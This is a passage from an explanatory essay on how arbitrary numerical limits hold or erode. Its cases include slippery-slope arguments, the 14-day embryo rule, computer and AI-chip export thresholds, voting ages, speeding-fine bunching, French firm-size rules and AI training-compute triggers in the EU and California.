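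A precedent is useful only if the player can tell whether he has broken it. A rule of "bed by midnight" rules out the excuses that "bed at a sensible time" would allow. Ainslie called such boundaries *bright lines*. He thought they helped explain why many alcoholics find it easier to drink nothing than to stop after two drinks, since two drinks and three are much more alike than none and one. People who overeat can't give up food, so they have to draw a line somewhere on a continuous scale, as David Friedman does at a weight of 160 pounds.

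Ainslie also saw a drawback to treating every choice as a test of the rule. It makes lapses rare, but someone who does stay up late one night may see that as evidence that the rule has failed and give it up altogether.

### When to refuse a small gain

The player's decision at midnight is an example of a more general condition. Let g be the gain from taking one step over the line, L the loss if the line then collapses, and q the probability that this step makes it collapse. Refusing the step is worthwhile if

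g < qL

For the player, g is the advantage of playing tonight, 4.0 − 3.3, or about 0.67. Suppose that a collapse means staying up on the next six nights too. On the same assumptions, those six late nights would cost him about 1.70 at their present value. He should go to bed if

0.67 < q × 1.70

which is true if q is greater than about 39 per cent. If he cares only about the next two nights, L is only 0.90, and q has to be above 74 per cent. The rule is easier to keep for someone who expects to rely on it for a long time.

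In politics, a group can use the same condition to decide whether to accept a change that it would otherwise welcome. Here q is the *added* probability of collapse. If a limit has a 30 per cent chance of collapsing anyway, and a concession raises this to 35 per cent, q is 5 per cent. q can also be negative. When a limit is so out of date that officials are about to stop enforcing it, a modest increase may make it more likely to survive, and then even people who care only about keeping some limit should support the change.

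### How one small change helps the next

The law professor Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, examines how accepting one decision can make a later one more likely. His main example is the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation, which could happen in several ways:

- People may come to think of owning a gun as a privilege that the government grants and can take away.
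- Winning on registration may give gun-control supporters political momentum.
- Registration may discourage people from buying guns, leaving fewer owners to vote against confiscation.
- A register tells the police which houses to search, so confiscation becomes cheaper.
- People may ignore registration because it is a small change, then ignore the next small change, until the total is close to confiscation.

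The last of these, which Volokh calls *small change tolerance*, matters most for numbers, because a number can move by very small amounts. Suppose that each increase of 1 mph in a speed limit does $20,000 of harm to a residents' group, and that fighting a proposal costs the group $50,000. The group will fight a single increase of 10 mph, which would do $200,000 of harm. It won't fight any of ten separate increases of 1 mph, although together they do the same harm. People may also keep quiet because they don't want to look petty or extreme. Volokh suggests that people who worry about small changes adding up adopt a presumption against even small changes unless the benefit is very large.

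He also explains why slopes are often less slippery than people fear. Suppose most legislators prefer a limit of 65 to one of 75, but they agree to raise it from 65 to 70. Each has a favourite limit and likes other limits less the further they are from it (economists call such preferences *single-peaked*). Anyone who prefers 75 to 70 must have a favourite above 70, and so must also prefer 70 to 65. That person therefore prefers 75 to 65. Most legislators do not, so a further increase to 75 will fail.

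This reasoning fails if the first step changes the costs of the second. Suppose 40 per cent of voters want confiscation whatever it costs, 40 per cent always oppose it, and 20 per cent would support it only if the police knew where the guns were. Confiscation then loses 60 to 40 without a register and wins 60 to 40 with one, though nobody has changed their opinion about guns or been careless about small changes. Volokh thinks that lower costs and easier legal searches are the only fairly plausible routes from registration to confiscation, so even his main example gives little support to small change tolerance.

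If people can't rule out the second step, they may reject a first step that most of them would like. Volokh calls this the *slippery slope inefficiency*. He suggests that constitutional rights can reduce it, since gun owners might accept registration more readily if a court would strike down confiscation. Like Gandhi's oath, such a right makes the first step safer by guarding against later ones.

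### Why expect a collapse at an arbitrary number?

A limit of 65 has no property that a limit of 66 lacks, so a high q has to come from what people expect of each other. Defending a limit takes effort, and that effort is mostly wasted if others don't join in. While the limit is 65, its defenders all know which number to defend. If it moves to 66, some may want to hold it there while others think 70 is the next sensible place to stop, so each has less reason to expect support.

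Alexander illustrates this with a country in which 49 per cent of people are atheists who hate religion and the rest belong to 51 small religions, each with 1 per cent. A member of one religion may not mind a ban on another. But after three bans, the remaining believers make up only 48 per cent, and the atheists can outvote them. All 51 religions would be safer if they defended one another. Each can expect the others to support the rule "ban nobody", but every group would interpret "ban only the dangerous ones" differently.

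People can easily overestimate q, and those who dislike a change for other reasons have an incentive to exaggerate it. Alexander acknowledges that several European countries have banned Holocaust denial for years without going on to ban unpopular opinions in general. He suggests that tradition has turned the limits of these exceptions into new stopping points. If there is another obvious stopping point nearby, q is probably low.

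Precedent can raise q, because people learn more when a number moves for the first time. Suppose observers think there is a 90 per cent chance that a legislature regards a limit as settled, in which case it would approve only 2 per cent of proposals to raise it. Otherwise, it would approve half of them. Observers therefore give the next proposal a 7 per cent chance of passing. If it passes, they should conclude that the legislature probably doesn't regard the limit as settled, and give the following proposal a 37 per cent chance. Campaigners who had thought it pointless to propose an increase may now do so.

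Raising a tax threshold that the government adjusts every year has no such effect, because everyone already knows that it moves.

### Fourteen days

In 1984, a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that researchers stop growing human embryos in the laboratory 14 days after fertilisation. That limit falls just before the *primitive streak* appears, at about 15 days. This band of cells marks where the body will form, and after it appears an embryo can hardly ever split into twins. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had proposed a later limit of 17 days, when the nervous system begins to develop.

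According to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, Warnock freely admitted that the number was arbitrary but said her committee had not drawn it out of a hat. She wanted a clear limit, and "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records." Parliament made the limit law in 1990. The regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), describes it as 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first.

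BioEdge's *UK scientists to push for 28-day limit on cultivation of embryos* reports that hardly anyone questioned the limit for its first quarter of a century, mostly because researchers could not keep embryos alive for more than a few days. They would have gained almost nothing from moving it (g was close to zero), so even people who thought a collapse very unlikely had no reason to ask for a change. We can therefore learn little from those years about how strong the limit was.

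In 2016, teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University kept embryos alive for about 13 days and ended the experiments because of the 14-day limit. Calls to extend it began almost at once. One supporter of a change, quoted by BioEdge, wanted "a further week, to 21 days," while some British scientists wanted 28. Nobody prominent asked for 15 days, and the advocates chose whole weeks, much as lawmakers choose whole years for age limits.

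The first official change came in 2021, when the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research without choosing a new number. It described an oversight process that could decide whether a project's scientific aims justified going past 14 days, according to BioNews' *Public open to doubling of 14-day limit on embryo research*. The society's guidelines influence laboratories and funders around the world, but they can't override national law.

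The British limit on embryo research has stayed at 14 days even though the regulator, the HFEA, now wants to extend it, which suggests that the limit doesn't hold only because nobody challenges it. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that the HFEA announced its position in 2024. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics then began a major review of the limit and planned to publish its report in autumn 2026. The Council's *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5* (2026) records that its advisers wanted the accompanying report on public opinion to include people who favoured a lower limit or none at all. In early December, the Council's *Public dialogue* still treated changing the rule as an open question.

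Dutch legislators gave up a difference in kind, between using spare embryos and creating new ones, but kept the 14-day limit. Researchers had been allowed to use only embryos left over from fertility treatment, which were already too developed for studying the first hours after fertilisation. On 10 November 2026, the Dutch senate voted by 38 to 35 to let them create embryos for research. *Senators back plan to cultivate embryos for scientific research* (Darroch, 2026) reports that one opponent, Ilse Bezaan of the far-right PVV, warned that "we shouldn't open the door to a sliding scale." But researchers may keep the new embryos for at most 14 days, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026).

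So the limit has held for about ten years since researchers first had a practical reason to exceed it, though it is harder to say why. Fear of a slippery slope is one possible reason. Another is that changing the limit takes an act of Parliament, and governments can avoid a controversial vote by doing nothing. International precedent may also help. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* points out that a longer British limit would no longer match the one that most other countries use. Researchers also have a partial substitute in embryo-like models grown from stem cells, which, according to PoliticsHome, Britain does not currently regulate as embryos. As these models improve, researchers have less to gain from moving the limit.

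### Computers that outgrew their limit

American limits on computer exports moved much more easily. During the 1990s, exporters needed a licence to sell many countries computers above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1994 the government raised its cutoff for a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 1,500.

In 1995, the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. About fifty of them, including China, India and Russia, went into Tier 3, where the licensing cutoff depended on whether the buyer was military or civilian. The table shows the Tier 3 cutoffs in MTOPS.

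| Announced | Military buyers | Civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Congress tried to slow this down. After reports that Russian nuclear weapons laboratories had obtained American computers, it passed a law in 1997 that required exporters to notify the government before selling machines above 2,000 MTOPS to Tier 3 countries. The president could raise that level only after sending Congress a justification and waiting 180 days. A waiting period was still under way in 1999 when Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that exceeded 2,000 MTOPS. In an advertisement showing tanks around the computer, Apple boasted that the government had classified it as a weapon.

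The five increases in two and a half years were a response to faster computers rather than a slippery slope. Unlike a limit on the age of an embryo, a fixed limit on computer speed applies to a different set of machines each year. In 1995, a computer rated at 2,000 MTOPS was powerful and few companies made one, but by 1999 a student could buy one. Keeping the number would have meant extending the controls to ordinary products, which foreign buyers could easily have found elsewhere.

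Official reviews questioned whether each increase was justified. A Stanford study that the government commissioned before the 1995 change concluded that machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS would soon be too widely available to control. In 1998 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the study lacked enough evidence for this conclusion and had not assessed what countries of concern could do with such machines, although the government had asked for that assessment. In 2000 the GAO called the whole system ineffective, partly because buyers could link several slower computers together. In 2002 it criticized the justification for the latest increase, to 190,000 MTOPS, for not addressing the fact that some countries would now be able to buy machines they had struggled to build themselves.

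The government seems to have been keeping pace with faster computers and also easing the stricter limit on military buyers. If ordinary computers doubled in speed every eighteen months, a common rule of thumb, they became about 18 times faster between October 1995 and January 2002. The civilian cutoff rose by a factor of 27, a little more than needed to keep pace, while the cutoff for military buyers rose by a factor of 95. Without a licence, a civilian buyer in 1995 could get a machine 3.5 times as fast as a military buyer could, but by August 2000 there was no difference. Faster computers can't explain why the gap closed, because they affected both cutoffs. The government may have decided that it could not stop civilian buyers from passing machines on to the military, which would be a good reason, or it may have given in to exporters.

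In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure of speed. It has raised the new cutoff several times too, and hardly anyone would now expect such a cutoff to stay the same.

### From 21 to 18 to 16

The usual minimum voting age in Britain and the United States was 21 for centuries. Georgia lowered it to 18 in 1943, soon after the federal government began drafting 18-year-olds for the Second World War. "Old enough to fight, old enough to vote" became a slogan, and it returned during the Vietnam War. A few states chose ages in between. Alaska and Hawaii, for example, had voting ages of 19 and 20 when they became states in 1959.

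In 1970, Congress tried to set the voting age at 18 for all elections, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that it could do so only for federal ones. Many states would have had to keep two lists of voters, one for federal elections and one for state and local elections. Enough states approved the Twenty-sixth Amendment, which applied 18 to both, in about a hundred days, because having a single voting age had become more important than choosing the best one.

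In Britain, an all-party parliamentary conference recommended a voting age of 20 in 1968. A separate committee on the age of majority had recommended letting people sign contracts and marry without their parents' consent at 18. Parliament chose 18 for voting too. Choosing 20 would have been a smaller change, but 18 was about to become the general age of adulthood.

No major campaign has ever tried to lower the voting age by a month. One reason is that changing a law has a fixed cost, F, for the campaign, the legislative time and the new paperwork. In a country with 720,000 people of each age, lowering the voting age by a month gives the vote to 60,000 people, while lowering it by two years gives it to 1.44 million for much the same effort. As with the driving age, an error of size d causes a loss of about ½kd², so correcting it is worthwhile only if

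½kd² > F

If changing a cutoff is as burdensome as living with one that is two years off, the legislature will leave any smaller error alone. On this account, cutoffs stay the same for a long time and then change by a large amount, even if nobody believes in slippery slopes.

When lawmakers change the voting age, they usually choose 18 or, more recently, 16, ages that already matter in other laws. The fixed effort and expense of changing a law don't explain that choice. Brazil gave 16-year-olds an optional vote in 1988. Austria lowered its voting age to 16 in 2007, and Scotland and Wales later did so for elections to their own parliaments. In July 2025, the British government announced that it would do the same for all elections. Lawmakers sometimes choose a less conspicuous age, as Greece did with 17.

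Each time a country has proposed lowering the voting age, opponents have asked where it will end. Almost four decades passed between Britain lowering it to 18 and Austria lowering it to 16, and most countries still use 18. Moving away from 21 evidently did not make every lower age equally acceptable. Eighteen was already an obvious place to stop, which kept q low.

The changes mostly go in one direction, though. A party that proposes to take the vote away from 16-year-olds risks losing their votes at the next election. This change in political power, as Volokh would call it, makes a lower voting age hard to reverse, so a legislature that isn't sure about 16 can't safely treat it as an experiment.

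### Lapses and corrections

Lapses and justified corrections can move a number in the same direction, so the movement alone doesn't show which has happened. One test is whether the people who set the number would have approved of the change if they had known what the people changing it knew. The original Gandhi would object to the sixth pill, because only his reluctance to murder has changed. He might agree to a sixth if he learned that each pill was half as strong as he had thought.

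The export limits partly pass this test. The officials who chose 2,000 MTOPS wanted to control rare and powerful machines, and would hardly have wanted the limit to cover desktop computers. But they might well have objected to dropping the stricter limit for military buyers. The 55 mph national speed limit also lost much of its purpose once the oil crisis ended.

Voting ages mostly fail the test, because many people who defended 21 thought 18-year-olds were too immature to vote and would have kept thinking so. But that doesn't make the change a mistake, since later voters may have had better values. The test can detect a change in values, but not whether the new values are worse.

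The embryo limit is the hardest of the three to judge. The primitive streak still appears at about the same time, so the biological reason for stopping near 14 days is as good as it was in 1984. But researchers could now learn more by continuing past that point. This is relevant, and Warnock's committee might have chosen differently if it had known, but people who are tempted to cross a limit always have something to gain by crossing it.

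A new limit is easier to defend if the reason for moving it also gives a reason to stop there. Supporters of a 28-day limit on embryo research argue that tissue donated after abortions is rarely available from before about the fourth week, but that researchers can use it to study later development. If Parliament extends the limit for this reason, it will have an answer to anyone who later asks for 35 days. If it does so because another two weeks make little difference, others can use the same argument to ask for a further extension.

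## How do people behave just below the limit?

People who can't change a limit or get an exemption can still adjust their behavior to stay within it. A driver can slow from 123 km/h to 120, and a firm with 49 employees can put off hiring another. Both are then within the law, but whether the law has achieved anything depends on what people changed to comply.

### An empty range and a cluster

A *notch* is a jump in cost or duty at a cutoff. Suppose drivers on a motorway pay €80 for any speed above 120 km/h, and cameras catch one in forty of them. The expected cost of going over is then €2. Suppose also that slowing down by d km/h from his preferred speed costs a driver 0.02d² euros in lost time and enjoyment. (These figures are invented.) He will slow down to 120 if

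0.02d² < 2

which is true when d is less than 10.

| Preferred speed | Cost of slowing to 120 | Expected fine avoided | Speed chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121 | €0.02 | €2 | 120 |
| 125 | €0.50 | €2 | 120 |
| 129 | €1.62 | €2 | 120 |
| 131 | €2.42 | €2 | 131 |
| 140 | €8.00 | €2 | 140 |

If the speed limit is 120 and 100 drivers prefer each whole-number speed, 1,000 of them will drive at exactly 120, including the 900 who would prefer 121 to 129, and nobody will drive at those higher speeds. This cluster at the limit is called *bunching*. The range just above the limit is empty because drivers who are going to risk the fine may as well go as fast as they like, and the rest can keep to 120.

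The chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the fine. If cameras catch only one driver in 160, the expected fine is 50 cents, and only drivers who prefer speeds less than 5 km/h above the cutoff will slow down to avoid it.

The driver who prefers 140 km/h ignores the notch, but a gradual fine would slow him down. If the expected fine rose by 20 cents for each km/h above 120, he would drive at 135, because each of the last 5 km/h is worth less than 20 cents to him.

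### Measuring the cluster

Real speeds are less evenly spread than this, so researchers must estimate how many people would have been just below the cutoff without a notch. They fit a smooth curve to the numbers further from the cutoff and compare its predictions with the actual numbers near it, as Dee and colleagues did with New York's exam scores. Suppose the curve predicts 1,000 drivers at each of 119 and 120, but 2,400 drivers in total travel at those two speeds. The excess is 400, or 40 per cent of the average number predicted for a single speed.

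Those 400 drivers would otherwise have been going faster, so the observed numbers above the cutoff are lower than they would have been without it. Researchers correct for this by raising that part of the curve until the whole curve accounts for as many drivers as they observed.

A cluster can also appear when nobody has changed their behaviour. Many Florida tickets were for 9 mph over the limit because officers wrote down speeds lower than the true ones, so a researcher who assumed the records were accurate would have learned little about how people drive.

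### Steps on the German motorway

German speeding fines rise in steps, and cameras record the speeds, so officers cannot lower them. In *Bunching on the Autobahn?*, Traxler, Westermaier and Wohlschlegel (2017) looked for bunching below the steps in about 155,000 tickets from motorway stretches with a 100 km/h limit. The tickets came from 2005 and 2006 and from January 2009 to March 2010. Germany raised the larger fines in February 2009.

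| Speed above the limit | Fine before February 2009 | Fine afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 16–20 km/h | €30.00 | €30.00 |
| 21–25 km/h | €63.50 | €93.50 |
| 26–30 km/h | €73.50 | €103.50 |
| 31–40 km/h | €98.50 | €143.50 |

Drivers know about these steps. In a survey of roughly 1,000 licence holders, the most common answer to where each of five steps lay was correct. Of those who admitted to speeding, 85 per cent said they would aim for a speed slightly below one of the steps.

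Their actual driving followed the steps much less closely. The excess was 36 per cent just below the step at 25 km/h over the limit and 42 per cent just below the step at 30. Drivers did not bunch at the steps from 40 km/h upwards, and no step had an empty range above it.

Part of the reason is that drivers find it hard to hit an exact speed. Speedometers may legally show up to 13 per cent more than the true speed, so a driver whose speedometer shows 130 km/h could be going 115. The authorities also subtract 3 per cent from the camera's reading and round down before setting the fine. Only about a third of drivers know this rule exactly. The rule also creates a false cluster, because readings of 133 and 134 both become 129. Traxler and colleagues had to correct for this before measuring the real cluster.

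Beliefs about cameras probably matter too. Drivers who don't expect a camera have no reason to avoid speeds just above a step, so they drive at speeds that more cautious drivers avoid.

Fines may be effective even when the cluster is small. After the 2009 increase in fines, the share of all measured cars going more than 20 km/h over the limit fell from 3.0 to 2.3 per cent, though something else may have contributed, since the comparison has no control group of roads where fines stayed the same. Over the same period, the excess below the 25 km/h step also fell, from 39 to 26 per cent. Drivers who stop speeding don't join any cluster, so a measure of bunching can miss some of the most useful responses to a penalty.

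The steps may also be easier to remember than the gradual penalties that Kolber prefers. Traxler and colleagues roughly estimate that a gradual fine would be better only if the change made no more than a further 12 per cent of fast drivers stop paying attention to the fines. They make strong assumptions, including that everyone who doesn't bunch is already inattentive, but the estimate still suggests that a smoother law can do worse if fewer people understand it.

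### The limit that drivers respond to

Many drivers go faster than the posted limit. The Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025) gives these figures for cars in 2024:

| Type of road | Over the limit | More than 10 mph over |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph roads | 43% | 4% |
| Single carriageways with a 60 mph limit | 9% | 1% |
| Motorways with a 70 mph limit | 44% | 7% |

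The measurements come from places where traffic flows freely, away from junctions, sharp bends and speed cameras, so the share of cars that speed is probably lower across the whole road network. The measured shares have fallen since 2018, when about half of cars exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads and motorways.

One reason drivers ignore the exact number is *enforcement tolerance*, a margin above the limit within which officials don't punish anyone. In 86 per cent of the German camera sessions, police in a 100 km/h zone issued tickets only for readings of at least 120 km/h, which count as 116 after the 3 per cent deduction. Fines for smaller violations are so low that they are hardly worth the cost of processing. A separate set of 290,000 speeds from single-lane German roads shows no bunching at the 100 km/h limit and only weak bunching at 10 and 15 km/h above it.

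Drivers can deliberately use a margin above the speed limit only if they know about it. Officials in a suburb of Prague ticketed only drivers going at least 14 km/h over the limit, but never announced this threshold. Drivers did not bunch just below it, and after getting a ticket they mostly slowed to just under the posted limit. A secret margin can therefore reduce the authorities' paperwork without becoming the new limit.

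Drivers respond to other drivers as well as to the police. In a motoring survey that the Department for Transport cites, 39 per cent of people who admitted to speeding on motorways said they did so to match the speed of other road users.

Whether such a limit holds depends on which of the three senses we mean. Britain's motorway limit has stayed at 70 mph for decades, so it holds in the first sense. German police did not apply the posted limit strictly, but they applied the higher one to everybody, so only the higher one held in the second sense. On British motorways, 44 per cent of cars exceed the posted limit, but 93 per cent go no more than 10 mph over it, and the average speed is 68 mph. These figures can't show how fast the same people would drive without a sign, but they are what we would expect if drivers treat 70 as a guide and choose their own margin around it.

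### Firms that stop at 49

Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees, including the duty to set up a works council. Some firms avoid them by staying at 49. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen, 2016) uses data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what this costs.

The estimate starts from a model by the economist Robert Lucas, in which more capable managers run larger firms. Without the laws that apply from 50 employees, the number of firms should change smoothly with size. With them, some managers who would have employed slightly more than 50 people stop at 49. The heavier the burden of the laws, the more growth a manager will give up to avoid it, so the burden can be estimated from the distortion in firm sizes. It is equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. For a firm with 50 employees who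 each cost €40,000 a year, that tax would be €46,000 a year.

The loss to the whole economy is much less certain. In an earlier version of the study, Garicano and colleagues put it below 1 per cent of GDP if wages can adjust freely, but above 5 per cent if wages can't fall. Employers facing the laws want fewer workers. If wages can fall, they drop until other firms hire those workers, but if they can't, some of the workers stay unemployed. Both figures are compatible with the same cluster of firms at 49 workers, so counting those firms is not enough to tell how much harm a cutoff does.

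Workers lose the most in both cases, although the laws are meant to protect them. Small firms gain, because they face weaker competition for staff and have none of the extra duties. A full assessment would also include the laws' benefits to workers in larger firms. But the employees of a firm that stops at 49 get none of those benefits, and neither does the person it would otherwise have hired.

### Chips designed to fit under a limit

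A manufacturer can get under a limit by changing one feature of a product and leaving the others alone. In October 2022, the United States began requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that both scored at least 4,800 for processing power (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

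Nvidia's A100 chip was over the first cutoff and exactly at the second. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a connection speed of only 400. It then did the same with its newer, much faster H100, selling a version called the H800.

| Chip | Processing score | Connection speed (GB/s) | Licence needed under 2022 rule | Licence needed under 2023 rule |
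|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | about 5,000 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | No | No |

The slower connection was a handicap, because training a large model requires many linked chips, but it could be a small one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a training run on A100s spends 90 days calculating and 10 days waiting for data to pass between chips. On A800s, the waiting takes 15 days, so the run takes 105 days instead of 100. Engineers can reduce this delay by letting chips calculate while they wait. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

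In October 2023, the US government dropped connection speed from its test, so a processing score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. It also added a cutoff for *performance density*, the processing score divided by the area of the chip. Without this, a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with several smaller ones that were just as powerful together. The new rule covered both the A800 and the H800.

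Nvidia responded with the H20. Its processing score was just below 2,400, where the next set of restrictions began, and its density was also low enough to avoid them. The rule no longer counted connection speed, so Nvidia could raise that back to 900, the same as in the H100. The second rule did restrict what Chinese customers could buy, because the H20 was much less powerful than the H800, but the designers had again reduced only what the government counted.

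The United States had raised its earlier MTOPS limits because ordinary computers outgrew them. This time the limit measured too little of what made a chip useful, so changing the number would not have solved the problem.

### Advancing without crossing a red line

Governments also use this tactic against each other. A *red line* is a limit that one state announces to another, with a threat to punish anyone who crosses it. The political scientist Dan Altman studies how states make gains at an opponent's expense while staying just short of such lines.

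One of his cases is the Berlin crisis of 1948. Soviet forces closed the roads and railways into West Berlin but did not attack the Western troops there. The Western powers flew supplies over the blockade instead of trying to force their way through by road, so the Soviet Union would have had to shoot down aircraft to stop them. Each side looked for a move that left the other to decide whether to start a war.

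Altman and Miller ask the same question about nuclear programmes. A state that wants to stop another from getting nuclear weapons might draw its line at enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one. Wherever it draws the line, the other state can look for ways to advance without crossing it. If the line forbids only tests, for instance, the other state could build a weapon and not test it.

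Altman counts arbitrariness among the weaknesses that make a red line easy to exploit, along with imprecision and difficulty of verification. This weakens the idea that arbitrary cutoffs hold well. If nothing important changes at a line, an opponent can step slightly over it and ask whether such a small difference is worth a war. An exact number makes a line more precise and sometimes easier to verify, but it doesn't make the line less arbitrary.

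The cost of punishment explains much of the difference between red lines and speed limits. As with the small gains in the previous section, let L be the loss if the line collapses and q the added probability that letting one violation pass makes it collapse. If the violation itself does harm h, and punishing it costs P, then punishment is worthwhile when

h + qL > P

At an arbitrary line h is close to zero, so the outcome depends on whether qL is greater than P. For a speeding ticket P is a few euros of paperwork, and even so the German police let the smallest violations go. For a military strike P is enormous, and an opponent who knows this can expect to get away with a small step. Altman and Powers (2022) warn in *When Redlines Fail* that an adversary can ignore a red line, though they don't think governments should give up red lines altogether. An arbitrary line between states is most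 likely to hold if the state that drew it has a proportionate way to answer a small violation that keeps P low.

### When staying just below is enough

Bunching is harmless when the number measures the danger itself and people get below it by reducing the danger. A driver who slows from 129 km/h to 120 is safer, even if he does it only to avoid a fine. If many drivers do the same, their speeds also become more alike, which Traxler and colleagues suggest could reduce accidents further. A cutoff worth having leaves little harm just below it, so it doesn't matter that these drivers are only just obeying the law.

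Staying just below a limit is a problem when people can lower the number while most of the danger remains, as Nvidia's customers could with the H800. It is also a problem when the danger comes from a total but the limit applies to each item separately. If a factory may release 100 kilograms of a pollutant a year without a permit, a company with 990 kilograms to release can divide the work among ten factories that release 99 kilograms each. The river still receives all 990 kilograms, even though every factory complies. Lawmakers can apply the limit to the combined releases of all factories with the same owner, but ownership is usually harder to check than the amount coming out of a pipe.

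The French firms differ from the earlier cases because a firm that stays at 49 employees really is smaller than it would have been. The cutoff at 50 is a *trigger*, a value above which extra duties apply. It is meant to spare small firms a burden they would struggle to carry, not to limit how large firms become, so every firm that stops growing to stay under it adds to the economic cost of the exemption. Lawmakers could phase in the duties between, say, 40 and 60 employees, so that firms would gain less by stopping at any one size, though some duties, such as setting up a works council, would be hard to introduce in stages.

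## Would a limit on AI training compute hold?

Like the French rule on firms with 50 employees, some AI laws impose extra duties on developers once a number passes a threshold. The number is usually *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute measures an amount of work, whereas the old American limits on computer exports measured speed. A small data centre can therefore use as much training compute in a year as a large one uses in a week.

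### Counting the operations

A language model consists largely of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. During training, a computer runs text through the model in small pieces called *tokens*, compares the model's predictions with the real text, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out the adjustments takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which brings the total to about six operations per parameter per token. The standard estimate is therefore

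C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The result is nearly four times the European Union's cutoff of 10²⁵ (a one followed by 25 zeros), but well under half of California's cutoff of 10²⁶.

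A second estimate of the total comes from the hours the chips ran. Meta reported about 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can do up to 989 trillion operations a second in the number format Meta used, though chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they ran at 40 per cent of their maximum, which is roughly what Meta reported, the total was 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The two estimates differ by about 16 per cent. A gap that large would matter for a model near a cutoff, but both estimates put Llama on the same side of both cutoffs.

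If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N should include only those parameters. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the correct estimate is 3.3 × 10²⁴, about a third of the European cutoff. Someone who counted all the parameters would get 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly conclude that V3 was far above the cutoff.

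### Triggers in force

The main cutoffs in force in late 2026 are as follows.

| Law | Who is above the cutoff | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as the Commission's guidelines interpret it | General-purpose models above 10²³ FLOP | Keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, summarize the training data |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ | Also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
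| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| California's SB 53 | The same developers, if annual revenue is above $500 million | Also publish and follow a safety framework, send the state summaries of internal risk assessments |

The revenue test includes affiliates' revenue, according to the National Law Review. Developers who exceed only the compute cutoff have much lighter duties. A California State Assembly analysis notes that even the larger developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, since the law sets no particular standard. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* reports that violations can bring civil penalties of up to $1 million.

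New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act also sets its cutoff at 10²⁶ and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

All of these cutoffs are triggers, which developers may cross if they accept the duties. A trigger can work even if many developers cross it, and the legislators who wrote it may not mind. A *ceiling* is a cutoff that nobody may cross. Several people have proposed ceilings on training compute, but no country has adopted one.

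The duties triggered by crossing the cutoff also cost little compared with training. Suppose the Californian duties cost a developer $2 million, a figure invented for illustration. Renting the chips for 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, assuming H100s at $2 an hour running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. A developer that wants 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is unlikely to give up a third of its compute to avoid $2 million in compliance costs. One that wants 1.01 × 10²⁶ might give up the extra one per cent, which would also save money on chips. So we should expect only a little bunching just below the cutoff.

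### Knowing the number before training starts

Developers can estimate training compute before they begin, using C ≈ 6ND, because they have to choose the model's size (N) and the amount of data (D) in order to reserve enough chips. The EU relies on this when it requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ floating-point operations or learning that they will.

One goal of California's law is for developers to know before training whether it covers them. Every year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, with the first recommendations due by January 2027. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it should prefer definitions that give developers that advance knowledge, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify. It must also consider similar thresholds elsewhere. Legislators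 seem to have had in mind most of the features that support a good cutoff.

The amount of compute that developers use after the main training run is harder to predict. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Developers may continue for as long as results keep improving. California counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). A model that had used 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations by its release could therefore go over 10²⁶ because of an update several months later.

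### Two round numbers

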